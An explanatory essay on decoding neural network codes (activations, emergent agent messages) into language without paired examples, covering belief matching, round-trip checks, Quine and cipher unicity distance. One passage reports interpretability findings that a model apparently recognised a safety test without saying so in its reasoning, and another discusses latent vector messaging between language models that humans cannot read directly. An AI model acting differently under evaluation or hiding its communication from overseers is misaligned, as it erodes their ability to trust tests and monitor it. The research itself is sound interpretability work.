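# Decoding a model's internal code into language without paired examples

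## The problem: two codes, one world and no dictionary

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, whose details are set by training on examples. The intermediate results are lists of numbers. These lists carry information, since a network that answers a question about Paris has to hold something about Paris while it computes, but nobody designed this code. A researcher trying to work out what a particular list means is roughly in the position of a linguist with hours of recordings in an unknown language and no interpreter.

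The lists come in several kinds. An *activation* is the list of numbers that a network holds at one layer, or stage of processing, while it processes an input. A language model produces a new activation at every layer for every word or word fragment it reads. An *embedding* is a vector (a list of numbers treated as a point in space) that a model assigns to a word, text or image so that similar items lie close together. For example, "cat" should be closer to "kitten" than to "invoice". A *learned message* is a vector that one artificial agent sends to another, having learned through training what to send. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) trained agents to play cooperative games in which neither player sees everything. The agents' messages were 64 numbers long, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of the numbers. The paper calls this code "neuralese".

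A translation would help people work alongside such systems, diagnose their errors and learn from their solutions, according to the slides for a talk by Andreas and colleagues. For language models, safety is another reason to want one. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that puts activations into words. Some of the resulting descriptions indicated that a model was treating a safety test as a test, in transcripts where its written reasoning never raised the possibility. If those descriptions are right, good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence about behaviour elsewhere, and someone reading only the transcript would not know that. Anthropic also warns that the descriptions can be wrong. They are hard to check because nobody has an independent record of what an activation means.

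### Paired examples and answer keys

Ordinary machine translation avoids this difficulty by learning from *paired examples*, or parallel data, which are items that mean the same thing in both codes, such as a sentence and its translation. Neuralese has no bilingual speakers to produce such pairs. Recording what a machine and a person each say in the same situation is not a full substitute, because they may mean different things. Andreas and colleagues give the example of two speakers facing the same difficult formula, one of whom says "not sure" while the other says "yes". A method that only counted which utterances occur together would wrongly treat these as translations of each other.

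An *answer key* also consists of pairs, but researchers hide it from the method and use it only to score the finished translations. A method can therefore use no paired examples and still be scored exactly. Guerin, Steinert-Threlkeld and Chemla (2024), in *The Impact of Syntactic and Semantic Proximity on Machine Translation with Back-Translation*, built artificial languages with 1,374 invented words each and trained a translator on 100,000 sentences per language, none of them deliberately matched. They could score it because they had written both languages and could generate 10,000 true translations for the test. They also used a second set of 10,000 pairs to choose which version of the trained model to keep, so a little information from pairs did influence the result. A code that nobody wrote may have no answer key.

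### What the two sides share

Without paired examples, a translator has to rely on *shared grounding*, the fact that signals on both sides depend on the same states, inputs or world. How much this helps varies a great deal, and a small example shows why. Suppose a machine emits X for red objects and Y for blue ones, and people describe coloured objects as "red" or "blue". The translator has to find out that X means red and Y means blue.

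Ideally, we would have records of the machine's output and a person's words in *the same states*. For example, the machine emitted X and a person said "red" for one tomato, and the machine emitted Y and a person said "blue" for one plum. If both are describing colour, a handful of objects is enough to match the codes to the words. Agents playing a game that people also play can come close to providing such records.

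More often the two sides receive only *the same kind of input*. The machine was shown one crate of objects and the people another from the same warehouse. No object appears in both records, so the translator can compare only overall patterns, such as how often each signal occurs and which signals tend to occur near each other. Guerin and colleagues set up their artificial languages this way, and the same limit applies to two models given different texts in the same language.

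Sometimes the two sides share only *a common world*. The machine's objects and the people's objects come from different places, and the translator knows little more than that both sets include things with colours. The translator then has only a *prior*, a model of which sentences are plausible in the target language. A prior can't help decode X and Y on their own. But if the machine also emits a signal Z, which the translator has come to read as "sky", then "Z X" could mean "red sky" or "blue sky", and the prior favours "blue sky" because people use that phrase more. That is wrong in this example, because the machine is pointed at sunsets while the people are writing about the weather. Such a difference in subject matter between the two sides is a *domain gap*.

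### Two dictionaries that fit equally well

In the two-crate example, the machine might emit X 70% of the time and Y 30%, while people say "red" 70% of the time and "blue" 30%. If X means "red" and Y means "blue", the machine's record translates into 70% "red", which matches what people say. The swapped dictionary gives only 30% "red". The frequencies therefore identify the right dictionary, as long as both crates hold the same proportions of red and blue objects. If the people's crate had held 30% red objects, we would have chosen the swapped dictionary by the same reasoning and with equal confidence.

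If both sides are split 50/50, each dictionary translates the machine's record into half "red" and half "blue", and collecting more signals doesn't help to choose between them. This is *ambiguity by symmetry*, where two or more translations fit the unpaired evidence equally well because the structure looks the same after relabelling.

Guerin and colleagues ran an experiment close to this one. They divided their vocabulary into two topics and drew each sentence from only one topic. When both topics were equally common, two training runs put about 65% of words into the right topic and the other two about 35%, as one would expect if chance decided whether a run matched the topics correctly or swapped them. A translator that had also learned a clean boundary between the topics would have scored either 100% or 0%. When they changed the split to 30/70, six runs scored between 55% and 76%, so most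 now tended toward the correct matching. The gain is modest, since guessing the topic in proportion to its frequency would score 58%, and always choosing the more common topic would score 70%, which only two runs beat.

A method can also fail to use helpful evidence in the data. In another experiment, Guerin and colleagues gave the words in both languages the same uneven frequencies, roughly as in natural languages, so matching words by frequency rank would have translated most of them. Their translator scored 10.1 on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's word sequences overlap with those of a correct one. The same translator had scored above 97 when the two languages were identical.

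The problem is worse with vectors than with two symbols. A common approach is to look for a mapping g that turns the whole cloud of source points into a cloud shaped like the target's. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) explain in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* why matching the clouds is not enough. Suppose that some rearrangement m moves the source points but leaves the overall cloud unchanged. Applying m and then the correct mapping produces exactly the right target cloud, but gives almost every point the wrong partner. For a bell curve with mean μ, one such rearrangement is the mirror image m(x) = 2μ − x. Under mild conditions, every continuous distribution has such rearrangements. In practice, a mapping can turn a handwritten 2 into a printed 9 even when the full set of printed digits it produces looks flawless.

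One paired example would be enough to decide between the two dictionaries for X and Y. Shrestha and colleagues prove that one is also enough for continuous data under a sparsity condition, which roughly means that each number in the source influences only a few of the numbers in the target. On a two-dimensional test problem, a single pair cut the translation error from 0.83 to 0.17. They used ten pairs for the harder task of turning outline drawings into pictures of shoes lying on their side, because real images meet the condition only approximately. Ten pairs is still very few, but it is more than anyone has for a code with no bilingual speakers.

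### Red or round

Symmetry is no longer a problem once the translator can observe both sides in the same states, but a signal's meaning can still be ambiguous because of *coinciding features*, which are different properties that occur together in every observed state. Suppose every red object in the records is round and every blue one is square. Even if the machine emits X whenever a person says "red" and Y whenever a person says "blue", X may mean "round". Observing a red square would resolve the ambiguity, while observing more red, round objects would not, because a machine that reports colour would emit X for the red square and one that reports shape would emit Y.

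Better data often solves this problem, but the philosopher W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that some cases can't be settled by any data of this kind. A linguist among speakers of an unknown language notices that they say "gavagai" when a rabbit appears, and writes down "rabbit". But whenever a rabbit is present, so are undetached rabbit parts and a brief stage of the rabbit's life, and "gavagai" might apply to any of these. A red square can show whether a word means "red" or "round", but no scene contains a rabbit without rabbit parts. Pointing doesn't help either, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but only after deciding which local expression means "the same", and a different decision there can compensate for a different translation of "gavagai".

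Quine accepted that translation can succeed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he took success to mean smooth conversation and predictable reactions, and thought that more than one translation scheme might achieve it. The entry also separates the rabbit argument, which concerns what individual words refer to, from his stronger thesis that whole sentences might have rival translations with different overall import. He later called the stronger thesis a conjecture.

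Gareth Evans replied in 1975 that the way words combine is also evidence of what they mean. Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, lays out the argument. Suppose "gavagai" means "undetached rabbit part" and the language has a word for "white". If that word applies to white things, then a brown rabbit with one white foot should count as a "white gavagai", because the foot is white and is part of a rabbit. Speakers would therefore use the phrase for such an animal if they meant "undetached rabbit part", but not if they meant "rabbit". Letting "white" apply to any part of a white thing doesn't save the odd reading, because a white foot is itself a white thing and its parts would still qualify. Restricting "white" to parts of white rabbits solves the brown rabbit case but gives the wrong result for white houses. Williams goes on to build detailed theories of meaning on Quine's behalf to meet objections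 like this one, so Evans's reply has not settled the debate. But Evans does seem right that, in practice, a signal seen in many combinations is much harder to misread than one seen only on its own.

### A texture without a name

The machine and the people may also draw different distinctions, unlike in the example so far. Suppose X marks objects whose surface has a certain fine grain that no one has a word for, and Y marks all other objects. This is *feature mismatch*, where one side's code distinguishes properties that the other side's code does not express. (A *feature* is any property of the input or the world that a code distinguishes, such as colour, size or camera angle.) No dictionary entry for X or Y would be right, but a method that has to choose between "red" and "blue" will still choose one.

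Whether anyone notices the error depends on the grounding. Suppose 70% of objects have the grain and, independently, 70% are red. A translator with two separate crates finds that the frequencies match perfectly and reports that X means "red". A translator with both signals for each object can count how often they agree. X coincides with "red" for 49% of objects and Y with "blue" for 9%, so the total agreement is 58%, which is what two unrelated signals with these frequencies would give. The error is therefore visible, but it would be harder to see if red objects tended to have the grain. Agreement might then reach 85%, and "red" would look like a decent translation of a slightly noisy signal.

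When no word fits exactly, the best translation depends on its purpose. Andreas and colleagues describe one language with a separate word for each of three shapes and another with only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. "Many" is the more truthful translation of "hexagon". But in a game where the listener must pull a lever marked with the shape's size, only "few" guarantees the correct pull, although it gives the listener a false idea of the shape. They preferred truthful translation, and their method, belief matching, chooses the phrase that would give a listener beliefs about the speaker's situation most similar to those the original message would give.

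### Why translating back does not settle it

Without paired examples, an obvious check is the *round trip*, which means translating into the other code and back, then measuring how much of the original survives. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017), which introduced the image translator CycleGAN, made this check part of training. The aim was to address the ambiguity described above, since a network that only has to match the overall distribution of target images may pair individual images at random.

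The round trip catches one kind of error, in which a dictionary translates both X and Y as "red" and the word doesn't indicate which signal to restore. A swapped dictionary still passes, because X becomes "blue", "blue" becomes X again, and the score is perfect. The same holds for any scrambling that the return translation undoes. *Risk Bounds for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Mapping with IPMs* (2018) states more generally that if the correct translation is followed by a permutation of the target items, and the backward translation reverses both steps, the pair has zero error on both the round trip and the match between distributions. *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space* (2020) shows this happening when CycleGAN is trained to translate a collection of handwritten digits into the same collection. The correct answer is to leave every image unchanged, but the network can learn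 something else, and any of the 3,628,800 orderings of the ten digits is a possible solution.

Guerin and colleagues measured how far apart the two scores can be. When their two languages had identical grammar and entirely different words, the round trip scored above 70 BLEU in every run, but the translations themselves scored below 7. In the sentences where the translator got the grammar right, it almost always translated a given word the same way, but that translation was usually wrong, as in the swapped dictionary but across a whole vocabulary.

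A round trip also doesn't require the intermediate text to make sense. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the technical paper behind Anthropic's method, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their round-trip objective alone would allow text unrelated in meaning to the activation.

Back-translation has a more mixed record between human languages. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on checking translated manuals for farm machinery, reviews the earlier findings. A bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" can still produce a perfect back-translation, and seeing a back-translation made 52 users who could not read the target language more confident without improving their translations. But in a study with physicians, back-translation caught a critical error in a high-risk medication instruction more often than an automatic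 quality estimate did. One likely reason it can work there is that the backward translator learned from real pairs instead of being trained to undo whatever the forward translator does. Pairs also made the translator of Guerin and colleagues work. For two languages with the same grammar and different words, adding 1,000 aligned sentences to the unpaired training raised its score to 96.0, while the 1,000 sentences alone gave only 31.5.

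## Agents in a driving game: translating messages by the beliefs they produce

In a game that both people and machines play, researchers can record the exact state in which a player sent each message. Earlier work on interpreting agents' messages mostly grouped the states that produced similar messages and tried to name each group by hand. Andreas and colleagues instead used records of states and messages to calculate translations. Their method, belief matching, defines a message's meaning as the beliefs it gives a listener about the speaker's situation. Vectors and sentences can both produce such beliefs, so a translator can compare them without a dictionary.

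### Cars in fog, colours and birds

The main example is a driving game on an eight-by-eight grid of roads. Two cars have random starting points and goals, and neither can see the other. At each step a car can go forward or back, turn left or right, or wait. The drivers have to communicate to avoid a collision, and there are several good ways to do it. For example, they could report their coordinates at every step, or only announce when they enter and leave the intersection. Anyone could tell which strategy the drivers had adopted if the messages were in English, but the agents send each other 64 numbers instead.

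Each agent was a recurrent neural network, meaning it carried a memory vector from one step to the next. At each step, it took in its own observation, its memory and the other agent's latest message, and produced a new memory, a new message and an estimate of the reward each action would bring. Training adjusted both the actions and the messages to earn more reward.

Pairs of human players, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, played the same game. The researchers told them they were driving in thick fog and could send the other driver messages of one to three words. The pairs played 382 games on five road layouts and sent more than 2,000 messages. The researchers set aside 100 games for testing.

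The other two games are simpler. Both players see the same two items, but only the speaker knows which one is the target, and the listener must identify it from the speaker's message. One game used colours and the other photographs of birds. The human messages for these games came from existing collections of colour names and written bird descriptions, not from people playing the game. A description written for one photograph may not distinguish that bird from the other one shown, which limits how well any listener can do.

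### From a message to a belief

Suppose a listener knows its own situation, c, and wants to know the speaker's, s. Before any message arrives, c already makes some speaker states more likely than others, and p(s | c) is the probability of each. When a message z arrives, the listener can ask how likely the speaker would be to send z in each state. Bayes' rule combines the two:

p(s | z, c) = p(z | s) · p(s | c) / Σ p(z | s′) · p(s′ | c)

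The sum runs over every possible speaker state s′, and the result is the belief that z produces. The same formula gives the belief that an English phrase w produces, with p(z | s) replaced by p(w | s), the probability that a person in state s would say w. The formula describes what an ideal listener could conclude, and neither people nor agents have to do the calculation themselves.

To compare two beliefs, Andreas and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For beliefs P and Q it is Σ P(s) · log(P(s) / Q(s)), which is zero when the beliefs are identical and becomes large when Q gives little probability to states that P considers likely. Two messages might produce the same belief in one situation and different beliefs in another, so the final score averages over the listener's possible situations, with more weight on those where the two messages are likely:

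q(z, w) = Σ p(c | z, w) · KL( p(s | z, c) ‖ p(s | w, c) )

The translation of z is the phrase with the lowest q.

An invented example shows how matching beliefs differs from counting which messages and phrases occur together. Suppose the listener thinks the other car is equally likely to be in the intersection or clear of it. The agent sends z nine times as often from the intersection as from elsewhere, so after receiving z the listener is 90% sure that the car is in the intersection. People say "crossing" 9% of the time in the intersection and 1% of the time elsewhere, and they say "careful" 40% of the time in both places. "Crossing" also makes the listener 90% sure, so its divergence from z is zero. "Careful" leaves the listener at 50%, for a divergence of about 0.37. Belief matching therefore picks "crossing", even though people say it less, because a phrase's overall frequency cancels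 out of Bayes' rule and only the ratio of its rates in the two places affects the listener's belief. A method that looked for the phrase people use most in the states where the agent sends z would pick "careful", which they say 40% of the time in those states, compared with about 8% for "crossing".

### Computing the score

The formula requires p(z | s), which counting can't provide because an agent almost never sends exactly the same 64 numbers twice. Andreas and colleagues had added random noise to the channel during training, which spreads each intended message into a small cloud of vectors, so similar states have some probability of producing the same vector. They also trained a second network to imitate the agent's messages without access to the agent's memory. This simplified the calculation but makes the translation ignore how earlier events in the game affected a message, except for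 what the other car's latest message conveys. On the human side, a small network fitted to the recorded data estimates how likely each phrase is in each state.

Summing over every state would take too long, so the method uses sampling. It draws a speaker state and a listener state together from the game, then draws several alternative speaker states compatible with what the listener sees. It computes how strongly the message and the phrase each favour the real state over the alternatives, takes the divergence over this short list, and averages over many draws.

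The method searches by brute force, scoring every phrase on a fixed list. For driving, the list contained every message that people had sent more than three times. For colours, it contained single words that appeared at least five times, and for birds, the 50 most common two-word phrases.

### A true belief or a correct action

Andreas and colleagues also considered a second definition of meaning, on which two messages are equivalent if they lead the listener to act in the same way. They call this definition *pragmatic* and the one based on beliefs *semantic*. The two usually agree, but the lever game with the hexagon was designed as a case where they differ.

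There are three equally likely shapes: a large one with few sides, a large hexagon, and a small one with many sides. The listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small". One language has a word for each shape, so "hexagon" gives the hexagon a probability of 1. The other language has only "few" and "many". "Many" gives the hexagon and the small shape a probability of ½ each, so its divergence from "hexagon" is log 2, or about 0.69. "Few" puts all the probability on the wrong shape, so its divergence is infinite. Semantic translation therefore gives "many", and the listener has to guess which lever to pull. Pragmatic translation gives "few", because it leads the listener to pull the correct lever, "large".

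Andreas and colleagues chose the semantic definition because they wanted to help users understand what the machine represents, as well as cooperate with it. This choice seems right for anyone checking the translations for faults, since a phrase chosen for its effect on the reader is a poor guide to what the system has computed.

### How much reward a translation can cost

Their Proposition 1 limits how much reward the semantic choice can lose. It covers a simple game in which one player sends a message, the other takes a single action, and the reward lies between 0 and 1. Suppose q is at most D for every message and its translation, and the listener always takes the action with the highest expected reward given its beliefs. Then a listener who depends on the translator earns, on average, at most √(2D) less than one who knows the speaker's language. With D = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2.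 Once D reaches 0.5, the limit is at least 1, the whole range of possible rewards, so the proposition guarantees nothing. In the lever game D is 0.69, but the actual loss is only a third of the reward, because the listener gets two shapes out of three right instead of all three.

The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which gives an upper bound on δ, the largest difference between the probabilities that two beliefs assign to the same event, in terms of their KL divergence. If the average divergence is at most D, the average δ is at most √(D/2). A listener whose belief is off by δ misjudges the expected reward of any action by at most δ. It may overrate the action it takes by up to δ and underrate the best action by up to δ, so it loses at most 2δ. The average loss is therefore at most 2√(D/2) = √(2D).

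One step in the proof needs an extra assumption. The score q averages over the situations in which the message and the phrase are likely, but the proof averages the lost reward over the listener's situations in general. The two averages agree if the listener's situation is independent of the messages but may differ otherwise, for instance when both players see the same pair of colours. The driving game also lasts many steps and has rewards above 1. Andreas and colleagues offer the proposition as intuition about idealised games, and it doesn't predict their experimental scores.

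*Proposition 2* covers people who communicate using different strategies. For example, some drivers might give their position on the map, and others their position relative to something else. The proposition assumes that no phrase belongs to more than one strategy (the *disjointness condition*), and that the agent's messages match the phrases of one strategy exactly, with q = 0, and those of the others only imperfectly. Belief matching then translates every message into a phrase from the matching strategy, even if hardly anyone uses it, because it chooses the phrase with the lowest score. In a weaker version, strategies may share phrases as long as they never use the same phrase in the same speaker state, and the translation is then a mixture of strategies that depends on the context.

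Disjointness is fairly easy to satisfy, because people who describe colours by lightness and people who describe them by hue already use mostly different words. An exact match is much harder to achieve. If no human strategy expresses the distinctions in the agent's code (feature mismatch), the proposition does not apply, and the user can tell that the phrase is a poor fit only from the size of the lowest score.

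### Results

In the main test, a listener received a translated message and two possible states, and had to pick the state the speaker had been in. Guessing would be right half the time. Andreas and colleagues compared belief matching with a random choice of translation and with a "direct" method that chose the phrase most likely to occur in the same states as the message. The last column shows how well the listener did when the speaker used the listener's own language.

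| Game and direction | Random | Direct | Belief matching | Same language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, agent to simulated person | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Colours, person to agent | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Birds, agent to simulated person | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Birds, person to agent | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Driving, agent to simulated person | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
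| Driving, person to agent | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

Belief matching did best in all six comparisons. For colours and birds, translations into English worked about as well as human descriptions. The colour translations did slightly better, at 0.86 against 0.83. Andreas and colleagues suggest that the agents had found a more effective way to describe colours than the people in the dataset. The translations may also have done better because the translator could choose the most informative word for each message, while people often choose a common one.

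Translation from English into vectors was much weaker. Part of the gap was probably unavoidable, because a vague colour name doesn't contain enough information to identify the target.

Driving was the hardest game. Belief matching closed only about a quarter of the gap between guessing and the same-language score in one direction, and just under a third in the other. The direct method did no better than guessing, as we would expect if people and agents were reporting different things from the same positions on the road.

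A second test measured how well an agent could drive alongside a person. The researchers replayed a person's moves exactly from a recorded game, translated the person's messages for the agent, and let the agent drive the other car. The average reward was 1.54 with belief matching, 1.49 with direct translation and 1.35 with random messages. Two agents using their own code earned 1.93, but they could respond to each other, while the replayed human driver could not. The agents completed the task 67% of the time with either translation method and 64% of the time with random messages. With only 100 recorded games for testing, a difference of 0.05 in reward is weak evidence that belief matching helped more than direct translation, so the case for belief matching depends on the belief scores.

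### What the scores leave open

These tests replaced human listeners with a "simulated person", a simple statistical model that scored how well the words in a phrase fitted each state, ignoring their order. Andreas and colleagues report that it matched the judgments of real people 83% of the time for colours and 77% for birds and driving. These figures are the same as the model's scores on human messages in the table, so the agreement may have been measured by whether the model could identify which state a human speaker was describing. If so, the model was tested against speakers, and real listeners might still react differently to an odd but informative phrase.

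The simulated listener and the translator's model of human speech were also fitted to the same human data. If that data misrepresented how people use a word, both would probably share the error, and the score would not reveal it.

The fixed list of phrases matters more when asking whether the two sides were describing the same features. For one bird, the best translations were "large bird", "black wings" and "black crown", and for another they were "small brown", "light brown" and "dark brown". Andreas and colleagues concluded that the agent appeared to tell birds apart by coarse attributes such as size and colour. But the list contained only the 50 most common two-word phrases from human bird descriptions, which are mostly about size, colour and body parts. An agent that relied on background texture would also have received such translations, as long as they correlated with texture. The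 agent saw each photograph as 256 numbers from an image-recognition network, so it could have used many properties that people don't mention. The score of 0.75 shows that the phrases often helped a listener choose the right bird, but not that the agent's message was about the properties they name.

### Is this really translation without pairs?

Andreas and colleagues say they had no parallel data. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, disagree, and group the method with earlier work that "crucially used parallel EC-NL pairs", where EC stands for emergent communication and NL for natural language. The classification matters to them because they present their own work as the first attempt, to their knowledge, without such pairs. They translated messages from image games using separate collections of messages and English captions.

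In the driving experiment, people played with people and agents played with agents, and nobody recorded which vectors and phrases meant the same thing. But a researcher who has the agent can put it in a state where a person spoke and record the agent's message alongside the person's words. The direct method learned from these records, and Levy and colleagues' description of messages and English strings collected "within the same games" fits them well.

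Belief matching learns from people which phrases go with which states, learns from the agent which vectors go with which states, and compares phrases with vectors by the beliefs they would produce. It doesn't assume that a person and an agent in the same state meant the same thing. If paired examples are items known to have the same meaning, then Andreas and colleagues are right that they had none. But they had something almost as useful. They could describe the state behind every message on both sides in the same terms, and they could query the agent about new states. Someone who had only intercepted vectors could not use the method, and the objection from Levy and colleagues is fair if one has that situation in mind.

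### Negation and other logical structure

A list of whole phrases can't show whether a message has parts that combine, as the words "not" and "red" do. Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, looked for such parts in a different game. The speaker sees up to 20 objects, some marked as targets. The listener sees the same objects without the marks and has to work out which are targets. An existing dataset contained 4,170 human descriptions for 273 such scenes, with a logical form for each description. Some described the targets by exclusion, such as "all the pieces that are not tan arches". Andreas and Klein trained a network to play the game without any language data. It played almost perfectly, again using messages of 64 numbers.

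Andreas and Klein compared the network's messages with people's descriptions in new scenes, because any two correct messages select the same objects in the original scene. They kept each message vector fixed, gave the listener network a different set of objects and recorded which ones it selected. They then applied the logical form of the human description to the same scenes, which produced two tables of yes-or-no decisions to compare. This method can distinguish features that coincide in the original scene, provided that some other scene in the collection separates them.

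The human description predicted 92% of the network's decisions about single objects. For 35% of messages, the two tables agreed completely, so those messages had the same meaning as the human description, as far as the sampled scenes could show. Many of the others came close. The alternative theory, that the network accepted only exact copies of the original targets, predicted 74% of single decisions and the complete table for 5% of messages.

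To look for negation, Andreas and Klein collected pairs of vectors whose tables matched a description and its opposite, such as "red" and "not red". They then fitted a single matrix N to map the first vector of each pair as closely as possible to the second. When they applied N to new messages, the listener network's decisions agreed with the logical negation for 97% of single objects and 45% of complete tables, where one wrong decision makes the whole table count as wrong. In a plot of the vectors, negation looked roughly like a reflection through a central point.

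"And" and "or" were less regular. Andreas and Klein multiplied both messages by a fitted matrix and added the results, the simplest way to combine two vectors when their order shouldn't matter. For "or", 92% of single decisions and 19% of complete tables agreed with logic. For "and", 90% and 37% did. The 90% is a modest improvement over accepting only exact copies of the original targets, which predicted 81% of single decisions, though only 1% of complete tables.

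The training scenes contained target sets that people would describe with "not", "and" and "or", so representing these operations would have helped the network do its task. A network trained on a different task might not develop such representations. The reflection could also make translation ambiguous. If messages and their opposites were equally common, the message vectors would be symmetric, and a translator with only those vectors could give every message the opposite meaning. Checking what the listener does in a known scene would prevent this.

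A later project on a similar game suggests that paired examples would not have solved everything either. UniReps' *Neural Babel* describes a speaker that sent 12 numbers to identify a subset of five objects, selected by one of 72 rules such as "red and circle". A translator trained on more than 1.3 million messages, each labelled with its rule, recovered the complete rule only 38% of the time. Much of the error came from the translator, which predicted each word separately, and 39% of its outputs were not valid rules. Valid outputs selected the right objects 71% of the time.

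The messages were also only loosely related to the rules. With the average message subtracted, two vectors for the same rule had an average similarity of 0.25, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. With only five objects, different rules often select the same subset, and the listener needs to know only the subset. The speaker may have been encoding something about the particular scene rather than the rule used to label the message.

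### Vector messages between language models

Language models now exchange vectors too. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), one model sends another its final-layer activations instead of text, and a small trained adapter makes them usable as input. The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) explains that vectors are attractive because they can carry far more information per step than words. It also notes that people need extra tools to read such messages, so systems tend to keep natural language for the parts that humans oversee.

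Belief matching would be difficult to apply to a language model. A driving game has a manageable set of states that a researcher can sample, but a language model's "state" includes the entire conversation so far, and nobody has a list of the possible states with their probabilities.

It is easier to test a message's pragmatic meaning, which is its effect on the receiver. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) reports such a test on models that generate text by repeatedly refining a whole passage. On an artificial task, the receiver was right 8.6% of the time without a message and 72.9% of the time with the correct one. With a message taken from an example that had a different answer, accuracy was 9.3%. When the researchers replaced the fact that the sender held, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases and gave the answer that fitted the new fact in 72.9%.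 The vector therefore carried that fact and did more than signal that a message had arrived. But the researchers already knew which fact to replace, so the test can confirm a guess about a message's content but can't supply one, as belief matching was meant to do.

Developers can also try to avoid the translation problem by training agents to use human language from the start. Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to describe their observations in words as well as to act. On a range of tasks, these agents outperformed agents that had invented their own code, and they adapted better to new partners. The approach requires descriptions to train on, so someone must first decide which features of the world to describe.

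## Ciphers and lost scripts: how much text fixes a reading

Belief matching needs a record of the situation behind each message. Codebreakers usually have only the intercepted text, but they can often recover a message beyond reasonable doubt because they know the sender's language. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon showed how to estimate how much text they need.

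### Shannon's unicity distance

A substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another letter, in the same way throughout the message. The key is the list of replacements, and there are 26! ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and picking out one key among 26! equally likely ones takes log₂(26!) ≈ 88.4 bits, which is the *entropy* of the key.

The text can supply these bits because English is predictable. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. In real English, someone who has read the preceding text can often guess the next letter, so each letter carries only about 1.5 bits. The difference, about 3.2 bits a letter, is the *redundancy* of English. Because of it, only about one in 2^(3.2n) strings of n letters reads as English. For ten letters, that is about one string in four billion.

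A wrong key turns the cipher into more or less random letters, which have only this small chance of looking like English. The expected number of wrong keys that still give a plausible message is therefore about

2^88.4 × 2^(−3.2n) = 2^(88.4 − 3.2n)

For a message of 20 letters, this is about 22 million keys. For 40 letters, it is about one in 800 billion, so a key that produces good English is almost certainly right. The change comes where the exponent reaches zero, at a length called the *unicity distance*:

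n₀ = H(K) / D = 88.4 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters

Here H(K) is the entropy of the key and D is the redundancy per letter. Stinson's textbook *Cryptography* takes redundancy to be 75% of the maximum, which gives 25 letters, and warns that such estimates may be inaccurate for short texts. One reason is that a message of 28 letters rarely uses the whole alphabet. Keys that differ only in the missing letters then give the same reading, so a reader can't tell which key was used and doesn't need to.

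The formula also applies to the red and blue objects from the warehouse. There are two possible dictionaries, so the key has one bit. If 70% of objects are red, each colour word carries 0.88 bits out of a possible 1, the redundancy is 0.12, and about eight signals should be enough to identify the dictionary. If the split is 50/50, the redundancy is zero and the unicity distance is infinite, which is another case of ambiguity by symmetry.

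Enough text doesn't guarantee that a given method will find the key, because the definition of "enough" allows unlimited computing time. Guerin and colleagues' translator, for example, failed to use word frequencies.

The more important assumptions concern what the codebreaker knows beforehand. A codebreaker who can't tell English from gibberish can't use the redundancy of English. Not knowing which language the text is in only slightly increases the amount of text needed, as long as the codebreaker has a good model of every candidate. A thousand equally likely languages add 10 bits to the key, or about three letters of text. If the language isn't among the candidates, the formula can't be used because there is no value of D to put into it.

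The codebreaker also has to know the kind of cipher. Suppose the sender shifts every letter by a fresh random amount. The key then grows by 4.7 bits with each letter while the text supplies only 3.2, so the message never becomes readable. Some key will turn it into any English sentence of the same length. (Researchers studying whale communication have derived related bounds, in which the complexity of the translator plays the part of the key.)

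Historical ciphers often meet both conditions reasonably well, and many are now being solved. *'Mixed feelings' as AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (Kitson, AFP, 2026) reports that AI is helping non-specialists to solve them. It describes a message that Napoleon ordered his staff to encode, which went unread for more than 200 years until AI solved it within hours.

### Reading Linear B without knowing the language

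Linear B is a script on clay tablets that Arthur Evans began digging up at Knossos in Crete in 1900. Its writers weren't trying to hide anything, but it was harder to read than a cipher because nobody knew the language and there was no bilingual text. The script had too many signs for an alphabet and too few for one sign per word, so most signs probably stood for syllables.

There was more than enough text to fix a reading, but no one could use its redundancy without a language to compare it with. Matching 70 signs to 70 syllables takes log₂(70!) ≈ 332 bits, so if each sign supplied even 2 bits of redundancy, 166 signs would be enough.

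In the 1940s Alice Kober, a classicist at Brooklyn College, found a way to make progress without one. She collected groups of words that began alike and ended differently. In modern transcription, which she did not have, two of these groups are

- a-mi-ni-**so**, a-mi-ni-**si**-jo, a-mi-ni-**si**-ja
- ru-ki-**to**, ru-ki-**ti**-jo, ru-ki-**ti**-ja

When a word's stem ends in a consonant and its grammatical ending starts with a vowel, one syllable sign has to cover both. If the ending changes, the sign changes too, but its consonant stays the same. The signs now read as *so* and *si* should therefore share a consonant, as should *to* and *ti*. Because the two groups of words seem to take the same endings, *so* and *to* should share a vowel, as should *si* and *ti*. Kober could put such signs into a grid, with a row for each consonant and a column for each vowel, without knowing how to pronounce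 any of them.

Michael Ventris, an English architect, extended the grid after her death in 1950. A complete and correct grid with 12 consonants and 5 vowels leaves 12! × 5! ways to assign the sounds, or about 36 bits instead of 332. One correct guess about a sign then fixes the consonant for its whole row and the vowel for its whole column.

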